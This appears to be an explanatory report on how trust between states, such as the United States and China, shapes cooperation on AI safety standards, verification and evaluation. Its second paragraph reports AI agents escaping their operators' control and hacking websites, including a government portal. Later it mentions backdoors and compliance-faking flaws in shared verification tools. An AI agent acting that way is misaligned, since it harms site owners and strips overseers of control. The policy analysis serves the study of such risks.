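# How trust between states shapes cooperation on AI safety and innovation

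## What trust between states means and what states try to share

Trust between states is one government's belief that another would rather keep an agreement than exploit it, held strongly enough that the first will accept some risk. Scholars of international relations have studied it mainly through wars, alliances and arms control. It now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments want to set common rules for the most powerful AI systems, rely on each other's tests of those systems, or trade the technology behind them. In each case, a government can be harmed by what its partner does next.

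Part of the demand for cooperation comes from risks that cross borders. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) lists infrastructure hacking and AI-assisted bioweapons among the dangers that worry both the United States and China. Another risk is that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, escape their operators' control. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents.

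### The technology in plain words

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of text and other data, using a computer to adjust billions of internal numbers called weights. The weights hold what the model has learned and fit in ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training. For the same reason, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its developer has put the weights online for anyone to download.

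An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen or whether it deceives its users. If testers find a dangerous ability, that shows that the model has it, but finding none is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because better testers might have found one.

AI chips are processors that perform many simple calculations at once. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, which developers house in data centres, large buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them. A customer can rent those chips over a network from another continent, so a government can know exactly where a chip is without knowing who is using it.

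### Trust and three things that resemble it

The definition above follows the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who treats trust as a belief that the other side prefers returning cooperation to taking advantage of it. Wheeler (2008) compares it with a looser definition from Aaron Hoffman, for whom one party trusts another when it predicts that the other will at least do it no harm. Wheeler objects to Kydd's approach, using an argument from the philosopher Martin Hollis. A partner that keeps its word only while it benefits from doing so will break it when something else benefits it more, and relying on such a partner is hardly trust. Kydd's definition is still more practical for someone drafting an AI agreement, because a government can collect evidence about another government's preferences but hardly any about its sense of obligation. Hollis's argument remains a useful warning, though, because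 preferences change and beliefs about them go out of date.

Trust between states is a belief about a particular matter. A government may trust another to report accidents honestly but not trust it at all with advanced chips. How strong the belief must be for states to cooperate depends on what each side stands to lose, and formal models express that threshold as a probability.

People often mistake shared interest for trust. Two governments can both want to keep AI out of the hands of bioterrorists and still fail to act together. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described the problem in 1755 with two hunters who can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his companion goes for the hare. The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson, in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, argues that states with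 compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policymakers misjudge the other side's motives, and that the resulting distrust leads them to dismiss cooperative offers. Two countries that share AI risks therefore have a reason to seek an agreement, but they may still not believe each other.

Trust between states also differs from friendship between their leaders. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, their third meeting of the year, they hugged at the aircraft steps. Xi had not gone to the airport to meet any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng (2026) reported these scenes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, alongside fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The leaders' warmth had not persuaded Washington to sell the chips. Trump said there would be no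 trouble "as long as you and I are in charge", but an AI agreement usually has to outlast the people who sign it. Personal contact can still lead to more durable trust. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, expected the two sides to start with farm trade, an easier subject than chips, because early results there could build mutual trust through a record of kept bargains.

Trust is hardest to distinguish from the confidence that comes from checking. A government that can inspect a partner's data centres may cooperate because it expects to catch cheating, whatever it believes about the partner's intentions. Keating and Ruzicka, in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, separate trust from confidence for this reason. They reject the usual signs of trust (cooperation itself, trusting language, a calculated acceptance of vulnerability) and look instead at hedging, the precautions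 a state keeps in case its partner lets it down.

By that measure, trust is scarce even among friendly neighbours. In *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, Stiles traced several centuries of dealings between Europe's microstates and their partners and found that most of the microstates hedge, agreeing only to arrangements with safeguards such as opt-out clauses. They still cooperate a great deal. Cooperation between two governments on AI therefore does not show that they trust each other unless we also know what precautions each has kept.

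### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own protection can frighten a neighbour into arming too, leaving both less safe than before. Scholars have studied this problem, which they call the security dilemma, since the early 1950s. The standard example is Europe before 1914, when, according to the British foreign secretary Edward Grey, each side saw the other's arms purchases as hostile acts.

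In an AI version, State A might fear that State B will soon have a model that can break into A's power grid. A therefore builds data centres, lets its developers shorten their safety tests, and uses its best model to find flaws in its own networks' software so that engineers can repair them. Officials in B see the building sites, the chip orders and a model that is very good at finding flaws in software B also uses. They cannot see A's intention, and A could use the same list of flaws for an attack. So B speeds up its own work, and A takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

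Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, set out the dilemma as a game between two players who each choose a peaceful or an aggressive action. With "hold back" and "speed up" as the two actions, the results for a normal State A are these:

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1 | −*l* |
| A speeds up | *g* | 0 |

Here *l* is greater than zero, so holding back alone is the worst outcome, and *g* is less than 1, so a normal state does best when both hold back. There is also a "bad" kind of state, which always speeds up. Neither state knows which kind it faces. If either thinks it likely enough that the other is bad, the only equilibrium is for both to speed up, even when both are normal and would have preferred to hold back.

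Much depends on *g* being less than 1. Someone who thinks that the first country to build a far superior AI will gain a lasting advantage over all others is in effect assuming that *g* is above 1. A state with those preferences would exploit a partner's restraint, so reassuring it does no good, and an agreement with it has to rest on checks and penalties. People who disagree about whether the United States and China can cooperate on AI often disagree about the value of *g*, though they seldom put it that way.

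Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe three ways into the trap: mistrust, where a state suspects the other's motives; misperception, where it sees the other's action wrongly; and misunderstanding, where it does not know what the other saw. Suppose a company's runaway agent damages a foreign network. The foreign government mistakes this for a deliberate attack and retaliates. The company's own government, unaware that anyone blames it, sees the retaliation as unprovoked. Researchers disagree about how common such accidental conflicts are. Kydd concluded from a model of a single encounter that conflicts between two states that both want only security are probably a small share of all conflicts, and a smaller share as information improves. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when states meet repeatedly, such conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of any one misperception shrinks towards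 zero.

At its worst, the dilemma leads to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it fears being weaker later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines what the United States could do about its own AI programme to make such an attack less likely. For this to work, the rival has to be able to see that the United States has good intentions. The paper lists technical problems that are still open, including how countries could prove to each other how their AI systems behave.

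### What states try to share

Shared safety standards are common requirements for AI systems, such as which evaluations a developer must run before release or how well it must protect its model weights. If a partner agrees to these standards and then ignores them, the state that complies loses time and sales and is still exposed to the partner's unsafe models.

Assurance is the evidence that a system meets the requirements, including tests, audits and documents. In joint assurance, two governments may run the same evaluation together and compare results, or one may accept the other's certificate without repeating the work, which is known as mutual recognition. If its partner is unreliable, a state may admit a dangerous system because of a careless or dishonest test, or the partner may use joint work to study the weak points of the state's models.

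The third kind of cooperation is the exchange of chips, models and research across borders. A seller risks strengthening a rival's armed forces, and a buyer risks coming to depend on a supplier that later cuts it off.

A state can take part in one of these and refuse the others. For instance, it can agree with a rival on what a safe model is while refusing to sell that rival chips.

### Three positions on trust, checks and speed

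One position is that trust supports innovation. The best argument for it is that a government that expects its partners to honour their agreements can let chips, data and researchers across its borders with fewer licences, and a company that has passed a test in one country need not pay to repeat it in others. Governments that stand to gain from more open exchange tend to talk this way. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi asked the Asia-Pacific economies to improve cross-border data flows and cooperate more closely on digital infrastructure, and he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). However, Xi was speaking of cooperation, and his listeners would have to infer any link to trust. Causation may also run the other way, with profitable exchange building trust, as Chen expected farm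 trade to do.

A second position holds that trust requires verification, meaning checks that let one state find out whether another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, but they cannot see intentions, which also change with governments. This position is common among researchers who design AI treaties, many of whom borrow from nuclear arms control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes the Russian proverb that President Ronald Reagan liked to use, "trust, but verify". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a staged plan that begins with governments tracking chips and opening secure channels between American and Chinese officials, and ends with a treaty that bans AI training above a set limit.

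The slogan is ambiguous, since checks might create trust or make it unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leans towards the second view, arguing that verification lets countries coordinate despite substantial distrust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that the openness current verification methods require could expose national secrets and give technology to a competitor, and that the major powers would struggle to find an inspecting body they all trusted. It proposes building the checks into the chips.

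The third position is that safety rules slow deployment. Tests, paperwork and approvals take time, so a country that requires them can lose ground to its competitors. Trump is the most prominent advocate of this position. He told the Shenzhen summit that his government opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning about innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. Reports differ on what Trump rejected. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as rejecting "globalist regulation", while IANS, working from White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation". The difference matters because a government could refuse global rules and still write strict ones at home. In the same speech, Trump said that the technology had "some bad elements" which needed careful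 management. The position is therefore compatible with accepting that AI carries risks, but it leaves open how much delay a given rule causes and whether the delay is worth it.

The three views are compatible. An official could think that trust brings growth, that only inspection can justify that trust, and that inspection will cause a delay of some months.

### Allies, rivals and third countries

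Allies have little fear of attack from one another. They worry more that a partner's laboratory has lax security, or that a partner might approve its own companies' products for commercial reasons. Smaller allies also worry about dependence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an American-led partnership in which allies would develop frontier models together while continuing to deny China the best chips. Members would gain access to models they could not build alone, but would depend on Washington to keep sharing them.

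Rivals have to consider that the other side may be using an agreement to catch up or pull ahead, so they tend to begin with steps that give little away. In September 2026, at a summit that brought no major breakthrough, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Competition between the United States and China also affects third countries. Many will never train a frontier model, but they buy AI services, and some host data centres. In November 2026 the United States moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). To earn American trust, these countries have to police their own customers, and they may lose Chinese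 business by doing so.

Public opinion probably varies along similar lines. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, hypothesises that people who distrust the major powers will be more willing to support military AI, and that the power whose conduct matters most will differ from place to place. For Europeans since 2022 it would be Russia. Elsewhere it might be the United States, where people see American protection as vital, or China, which is a competitor to some countries and a trading partner or neighbour to others. Although these are not findings, they give negotiators reason to doubt that an assurance that satisfies one public will satisfy another.

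## Estimating how much trust an agreement needs

A short calculation shows how sure a government must be that its partner will keep an AI agreement. It is harder to judge how likely the partner is to keep it, because most of the evidence is indirect.

### The threshold

In Kydd's version of the security dilemma, the two actions are to cooperate or to defect. A trustworthy state corresponds to the normal state described earlier, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit a partner that cooperates. Suppose an agreement commits both states to make their companies test new frontier models before release, and a trustworthy state values the possible outcomes like this:

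| Outcome for the state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | *R* = 4 |
| It cheats and the partner cooperates | *T* = 3 |
| Neither cooperates | *P* = 2 |
| It cooperates and the partner cheats | *S* = 0 |

Let *p* be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating then brings *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average, and defecting brings *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Cooperating is the better choice when

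*p* > (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

With these payoffs the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. A state that thinks its partner 60% likely to cooperate should stay out, even though it would like the agreement to work.

Nobody can measure such payoffs precisely, but the trust a state needs depends only on the ratio of two losses. The first, *P* − *S*, is what the state loses by cooperating with a partner that cheats, compared with having no agreement. The second, *R* − *T*, is what it loses by cheating an honest partner. The state needs to be 33% sure that its partner will cooperate if the first loss is half the second, 67% sure if it is twice the second, and 90% sure if it is nine times the second. Officials who cannot agree on the payoffs may still agree on whether the ratio is closer to one or to ten.

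Both governments must meet the threshold, so whether the agreement succeeds depends on the more suspicious one. The game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe gives the same formula with rescaled payoffs, and there too one side's doubts are enough to stop both. Even a trusted state defects if it doubts its partner, and the partner, expecting this, defects as well.

Trust also differs from *p* because it concerns only the partner's preferences. A trustworthy partner may still defect out of fear, so a government that judges those preferences correctly can still mispredict what the partner will do.

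### What the chance of detection changes

Now suppose the state has a chance *d* of catching a cheating partner early enough to pull out, for example by inspecting its data centres. It then gets *P* instead of *S*. The expected loss from cooperating with a cheat shrinks to (1 − *d*)(*P* − *S*), and the threshold becomes

*p* > (1 − *d*)(*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (1 − *d*)(*P* − *S*))

At *d* = 0.75, the threshold is 0.5 / 1.5, or 1/3. This calculation is cautious because it leaves the state's own payoff from cheating at 3. If the partner were equally good at detecting cheating, the threshold would fall to 2/9.

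Detection also changes what an untrustworthy state does. Suppose its payoff from successful cheating is *T* = 6, with the other payoffs as before. When its partner cooperates, its average payoff is (1 − *d*)*T* + *dP* if it cheats and *R* if it cooperates. Cooperating becomes the better choice once *d* exceeds (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) = 2/4 = 0.5.

| Chance of catching cheating in time | How sure a trustworthy state must be | What an untrustworthy state gets by cheating (cooperating brings 4) |
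|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 17% | 2.4 |

At *d* = 0.75 the untrustworthy state gets 3 from cheating, the same as the trustworthy state in the original table, so it has the same reason to cooperate. A partner's good behaviour under strong checks is therefore weak evidence of its preferences. If the checks weaken, the partner may start to cheat after years of compliance.

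These results depend on detecting violations before they do damage. Suppose inspectors eventually uncover 90% of violations, but only a third of those in time. Then *d* is 0.3, not 0.9. The trustworthy state must be at least 58% sure that its partner is trustworthy, and the untrustworthy state cheats because cheating brings it 4.8. Delay is especially harmful with AI, because a partner that has secretly trained a dangerous model still has it after inspectors find out. Later punishment can still deter cheating, and in this example a guaranteed penalty worth more than 2 would be enough. But it does not compensate the victim, who still gets *S*.

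So far both states have chosen at the same time, but the order of moves also matters. If one state moves first and the other can see what it did, the first gains nothing by cheating, because the second will cheat too and both will get *P*. The first state then needs to be only 50% sure that the second will return its cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this advantage depends on the second state reading the move correctly. With the payoffs used here, it disappears once the second state has a one in four chance of mistaking cooperation for cheating.

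The model treats each government as a single actor with fixed preferences and two choices, and it assumes that both sides know what each outcome is worth. In practice, a company may break the rules without its government's knowledge, and the payoffs shift as the technology improves. The best use of the numbers is to find out which assumption an agreement depends on most, by changing one at a time and checking whether the decision changes.

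### Costly signals

A state whose partner falls short of the threshold can wait for better evidence, or the partner can try to supply it. Promises alone are poor evidence, because a state that means to cheat can make them too. A costly signal is an action that such a state would avoid because it would lose or risk too much. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that these signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied this to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

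In the model, the two states deal with each other twice, with the main issue in the second round. The first round lets each state signal that it is trustworthy. If the stakes in that round are too low, an untrustworthy state will cooperate to lull its partner, then cheat in the second. If they are too high, a trustworthy state will not dare to cooperate. At stakes in between, only trustworthy states cooperate, so each side learns whether the other is trustworthy. Kydd concluded that two trustworthy states can always find such a first step, however little they trust each other at the start, and that less trust calls for a smaller step.

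That conclusion depends on how much a state can gain by cheating. In the example above, exploiting a partner is worth 6 to an untrustworthy state, while mutual cooperation is worth 4 to a trustworthy one. With these payoffs over the two rounds, no first step separates the two kinds of state if initial trust is below 1/3. An untrustworthy state would accept any risk that a trustworthy state would accept in order to be believed, because it has more to gain from being believed. Small confidence-building steps are therefore least informative when successful cheating would bring the largest gains, as many people expect in a race to build far superior AI.

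Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They ran 18 sessions with 321 participants at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and gave each either trustworthy or untrustworthy incentives. Players knew their own type but knew only the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a cooperator, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing if exploited. For an untrustworthy player, the first two sums were reversed. First-round payoffs ranged from a fifth of these amounts to double them. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

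The results supported the proposed mechanism but did not justify the optimism about it. Two trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high. A cooperative first move was a more reliable signal of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of these moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest.

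But cooperation was far rarer than the model's prediction. Under the model, pairs of trustworthy players always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The highest cooperation rate for any level of stakes was just over 40%, and even among players with a 2/3 chance of a trustworthy partner, it peaked at 54%. When that chance was 1/3, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time even at middling stakes. Initial distrust did lasting damage, contrary to what Kydd had argued.

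Much of the shortfall came from excessive pessimism. When cooperating was the sensible first move, trustworthy players defected 43.4% of the time and lost money as a result. In one high-trust condition, players who cooperated first could expect to earn 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for those who defected. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often than the cooperators did (65% versus 79% of the time).

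If trustworthy states behaved like these students, a government that was certain of its partner's preferences would still have to put *p* at about 57%, below the 2/3 in the first example. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that policymakers may reason better than undergraduates, in which case the gap would be smaller. Unlike diplomats, the students also could not talk to each other. Still, an agreement is likely to disappoint the states that made it if they trust each other only just as much as the formula requires.

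### Signals from domestic policy

Governments also judge one another by what they do at home. From 1985 to 1987, Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for persecuted Soviet Jews to emigrate, and Western governments came to trust Soviet intentions more. Political scientists recently added such choices to Kydd's model and found that domestic policy can start to build trust where a foreign policy gesture would be too dangerous.

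A domestic reform reveals more about a state's intentions than an arms cut does, provided that its preferences at home go together with its preferences abroad, because the payoff from the reform depends less on what the other side does. A state that cuts its arsenal is in danger if its rival does not follow, whereas a state that frees political prisoners gets most of the benefits and drawbacks whatever its rival does, so fear gives it no reason or excuse to hold back. The domestic policy need not be liberal to reassure another state. American officials became keener to repair relations with the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser after he cracked down on Communists in 1958.

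A domestic AI safety law would meet these conditions only in part. A country that makes its developers test their models gets some of the benefit, fewer accidents at home, even if no other country does the same. But if testing slows its companies, the harm depends on whether rivals use the time to pull ahead. The law also has to be relevant to the agreement. Strict rules on what chatbots may say about politics show that a government wants control over its own citizens, but reveal little about whether it would honour a limit on dangerous models. Requirements to report accidents or secure model weights would be better evidence, especially if officials enforced them against a favoured national company.

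### What a costly signal in AI could be

*Decoding Intentions*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats costly signals as a tool of AI policy and recommends that governments practise using them in exercises with allies and competitors. It warns that signals can confuse some audiences and that they create tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

*Demonstrating Restraint* goes into more detail about the hardest case, in which the United States might gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI and wants to convince rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. The paper borrows four types of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A government can tie its hands, so that it incurs a cost later if it breaks its word. It can also sink costs now, commit to future instalments that it will owe whatever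 happens, or take on an upfront cost that it recovers by keeping its word.

A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty when using AI would tie a president's hands, since breaking it would damage the president's credibility at home and abroad. However, American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have less need for a good reputation. Sunk costs and instalments work even less well here, again because the prize is so large. Both restrained and aggressive governments want to avoid a preventive attack, but an aggressive one has more to gain by avoiding it, so it would willingly spend money to look restrained. Funding research on making models follow instructions reliably is weak evidence of goodwill in any case, because developers already want their models to do that.

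The paper finds recoverable costs more promising. The United States could house many AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its commitment. If it broke the commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. This lowers *T*. With an exploitation payoff of 6 and a cooperation payoff of 4, the certain loss of chips worth more than 2 would remove the temptation. The paper notes, however, that the prize might be so large that no politically acceptable deposit could match it. An aggressive government with overwhelming power might also try to take the chips back by force.

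All of these signals weaken over time. A signal sent today shows the preferences of today's government under today's constraints, and it may reveal little about how a later government with far more power would act. The paper suggests that reassurance is more promising in less extreme situations. A rival unsure whether AI can give anyone that much power, or whether the United States would abuse it, may need only modest reassurance to decide against an attack.

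Most AI agreements have lower stakes, and for those it helps to ask whether an action would be harder for a state that meant to cheat than for an honest one. Endorsing a list of safety principles is equally easy for both. Letting a partner's testers examine a model before release is harder for a government that is hiding something. Publishing an evaluation that embarrasses one of its own companies is also harder, although a state willing to wait before cheating might accept the embarrassment.

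### What race models add

This assumes that *R* is greater than *T*, since otherwise trust cannot help. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a contest in which exploitation has the higher payoff. Each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability, so a country that slows down for safety loses whenever its rival does not, and both end up less careful than they should be. This result follows largely from leaving disasters that would harm both countries out of the payoff. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a competing view, in which a race makes war between great powers and loss of control over AI so much more likely that restraint is in each state's own interest. On that view, the obstacle is a lack of trust, and Kydd's threshold applies.

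An older model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows how rivalry affects caution when several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

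Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader, whose safety level is *s*, is ahead by Δ. The second-place team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win safely with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is its enmity toward the leader. Overtaking is the better choice when *s* is above Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader can be completely safe. A rival that believed the winner would treat it decently would have a lower *e*, so assurances about how a country would use its AI can make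 everyone's development safer even without an agreement on safety.

The most surprising result of the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues is that, on average, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because teams that discover a close race cut their safety to win it. The usual advice to be open can still apply to other kinds of information. In Kydd's model, for example, states benefit from learning about each other's preferences. Two governments could therefore share accident reports and testing methods while saying little about how capable their best unreleased models are. Keeping the two kinds of information completely separate is difficult, though, because an inspector who counts chips also learns something about the race. The reference entry *AI race* adds that if teams concluded that secrecy was safer, they might find it harder to trust each other.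 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing itself will also encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

Experiments suggest that a partner's behaviour depends on its position in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of one such game. In each round a company develops either safely, advancing by 1 at a cost, or unsafely, advancing by 1.5 and adding to its risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins a prize but then faces the setback risk it has built up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people played a race of this kind. Neither raising the maximum setback risk from 0.6 to 0.9 nor players' general appetite for risk made a significant difference to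 how often they chose unsafe development. Their choices depended on whether they were behind and what their opponent had just done. A government should therefore be wary of treating *p* as a fixed trait of its partner, because a partner that keeps a safety agreement while the two are level may abandon it after falling behind.

### What surveys say, and what they leave out

No one has published a direct measurement of how far the American and Chinese governments trust each other on AI, so public surveys are the nearest substitute. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in both countries and found nearly the same pattern in each. People trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Those who saw AI as good for society and favoured international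 cooperation trusted nearly all of these actors more, including the rival's government.

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, where people said in spring 2025 whether they trusted each power to regulate AI effectively. The median results across those countries were:

| Power | Trust it | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
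| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The medians combine countries with very different levels of trust. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China on this, but Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans were more likely to trust it than not. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most European publics did not.

In 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that people distinguish capability from trust. In 11 of the countries, respondents ranked China ahead of the United States on AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Yet people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japan's and then America's. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust, and 19% of non-Americans said they did not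 trust an American model. Public First did not poll in China, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes, so its figures don't cover the Chinese side of the most important relationship.

None of these surveys measures *p*. Pew asked whether a power would regulate AI well, which is partly a question about competence. A person could think American regulators are ineffective and still expect the United States to keep a treaty. Public First asked about products, and most of the people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

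The answers also seem to reflect general feelings about a country more than knowledge of its AI policy. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, the figure was 53% on the political right and 15% on the left. *Beyond Killer Robots*, which draws on a survey of 9,000 people, argues that most people know little about military AI directly and rely on mental shortcuts, such as their opinion of AI in daily life. Feelings about a country can change quickly. In the Lowy Institute's *Global powers and world leaders* (2026), the share of Australians who trust the United States to act responsibly fell from 56% in 2024 to 31% in 2026, although the two countries remained allies.

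Governments have intelligence reports, negotiating records and direct contacts that the public never sees, so their beliefs may be better informed than public opinion, or just different. Public opinion still affects whether a leader can get an agreement approved and what consequences would follow from breaking it. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* suggests a better starting point for estimating *p*: a prudent policymaker looks at the other state's interest in observing the agreement and at its reputation. An official can investigate both for a particular agreement by asking what the other state would gain from breaking it and how that state behaved under the previous one.

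## Choosing subjects that rivals can work on safely

Governments that trust each other only a little can still work together if they pick a subject on which betrayal would do them little harm. In the earlier example, a state had to be 67% sure of its partner. If being cheated left it with a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, it would need to be only 33% sure. Officials can therefore start by asking what the rival would gain from each proposed project if it took everything it saw and gave nothing back.

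### A screen for joint research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) screens safety research for four risks. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It might help a rival catch up with the leader. It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, studying how AI could attack a country's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. It might also let a partner do harm directly, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

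They apply the screen to four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are methods for confirming claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a threshold at which a model poses unacceptable risk. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and the last area is evaluation. In brief, they see these risks:

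| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely if they only confirm known facts | Unlikely if both sides limit what they check | Possible, about chips and data-centre security | Possible, through a flaw that lets a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Little, unless very detailed | None directly, but states may bend standards their way |
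| Infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, though partners would probably notice | Possible, about existing national systems | Possible, through backdoors or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluation | Only indirectly | Possible, through techniques that draw out a model's best performance | Likely for weapons and hacking | Possible, if testers get access to models |

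Bucknall and colleagues judge verification mechanisms and protocols to be easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluation, though they do not advise against shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that one side will shape the drafting to its own advantage. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that this has given China cover to impose telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations had largely pushed through. They regard such cases as exceptions.

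Verification is a good subject for rivals to work on together, despite two real risks. If one state built a checking method alone, the other would suspect it of hiding something in the method. Designing the method together reduces that suspicion, and the designers can limit what each check reveals.

The ranking rests on argument, not on measurements of how much past projects leaked, and it does not consider how valuable each kind of work would be. Its areas are also broad. Evaluation as a whole ranks low, but a joint evaluation of whether models make false or biased statements would reveal few secrets. Officials will learn more by screening individual projects than whole fields.

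### Case one: confirming a declared training run

Suppose two rival governments want a method for confirming each other's statements about AI training, such as a statement that a company used 20,000 chips for 60 days. Scientists from both countries would develop the method together, and each government would decide later whether to admit inspectors.

The project avoids the first risk because knowing how much computing a company used does not help anyone train a better model. It avoids the second if the method confirms only what the other side has declared. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A method that gave inspectors the full training records would create the second risk, because the records could reveal how the developer works.

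The third risk is harder to avoid, because a device that monitors chips may require detailed knowledge of their design, and visitors to a data centre can see how its owner protects it. However, some proposed devices do not depend on the chip's design. The scientists could also test their method on a research cluster shared by both countries, which would keep them out of company data centres during development.

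The fourth risk is that a partner could plant a flaw in the method and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the method in the open and paying people who find flaws. These steps would help against an outsider's mistake or a clumsy backdoor, but a government that found a flaw might prefer to keep it for its own use, so each side would still need its own experts to examine the whole design.

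The project therefore passes if the scientists limit what the method reveals and both sides can inspect every part of it. Such work has attracted interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong proposes that Chinese, American and other scientists work out together how to run independent checks "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". Even if the project passes, the method may still not work, because methods for verifying the use of computing power are immature and would have to withstand physical tampering.

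### Case two: testing for dangerous biological knowledge

If the same governments wanted to jointly test whether new models can help a novice make a pathogen, their experts would write the questions, agree on the answers, and run the test on unreleased models from both countries.

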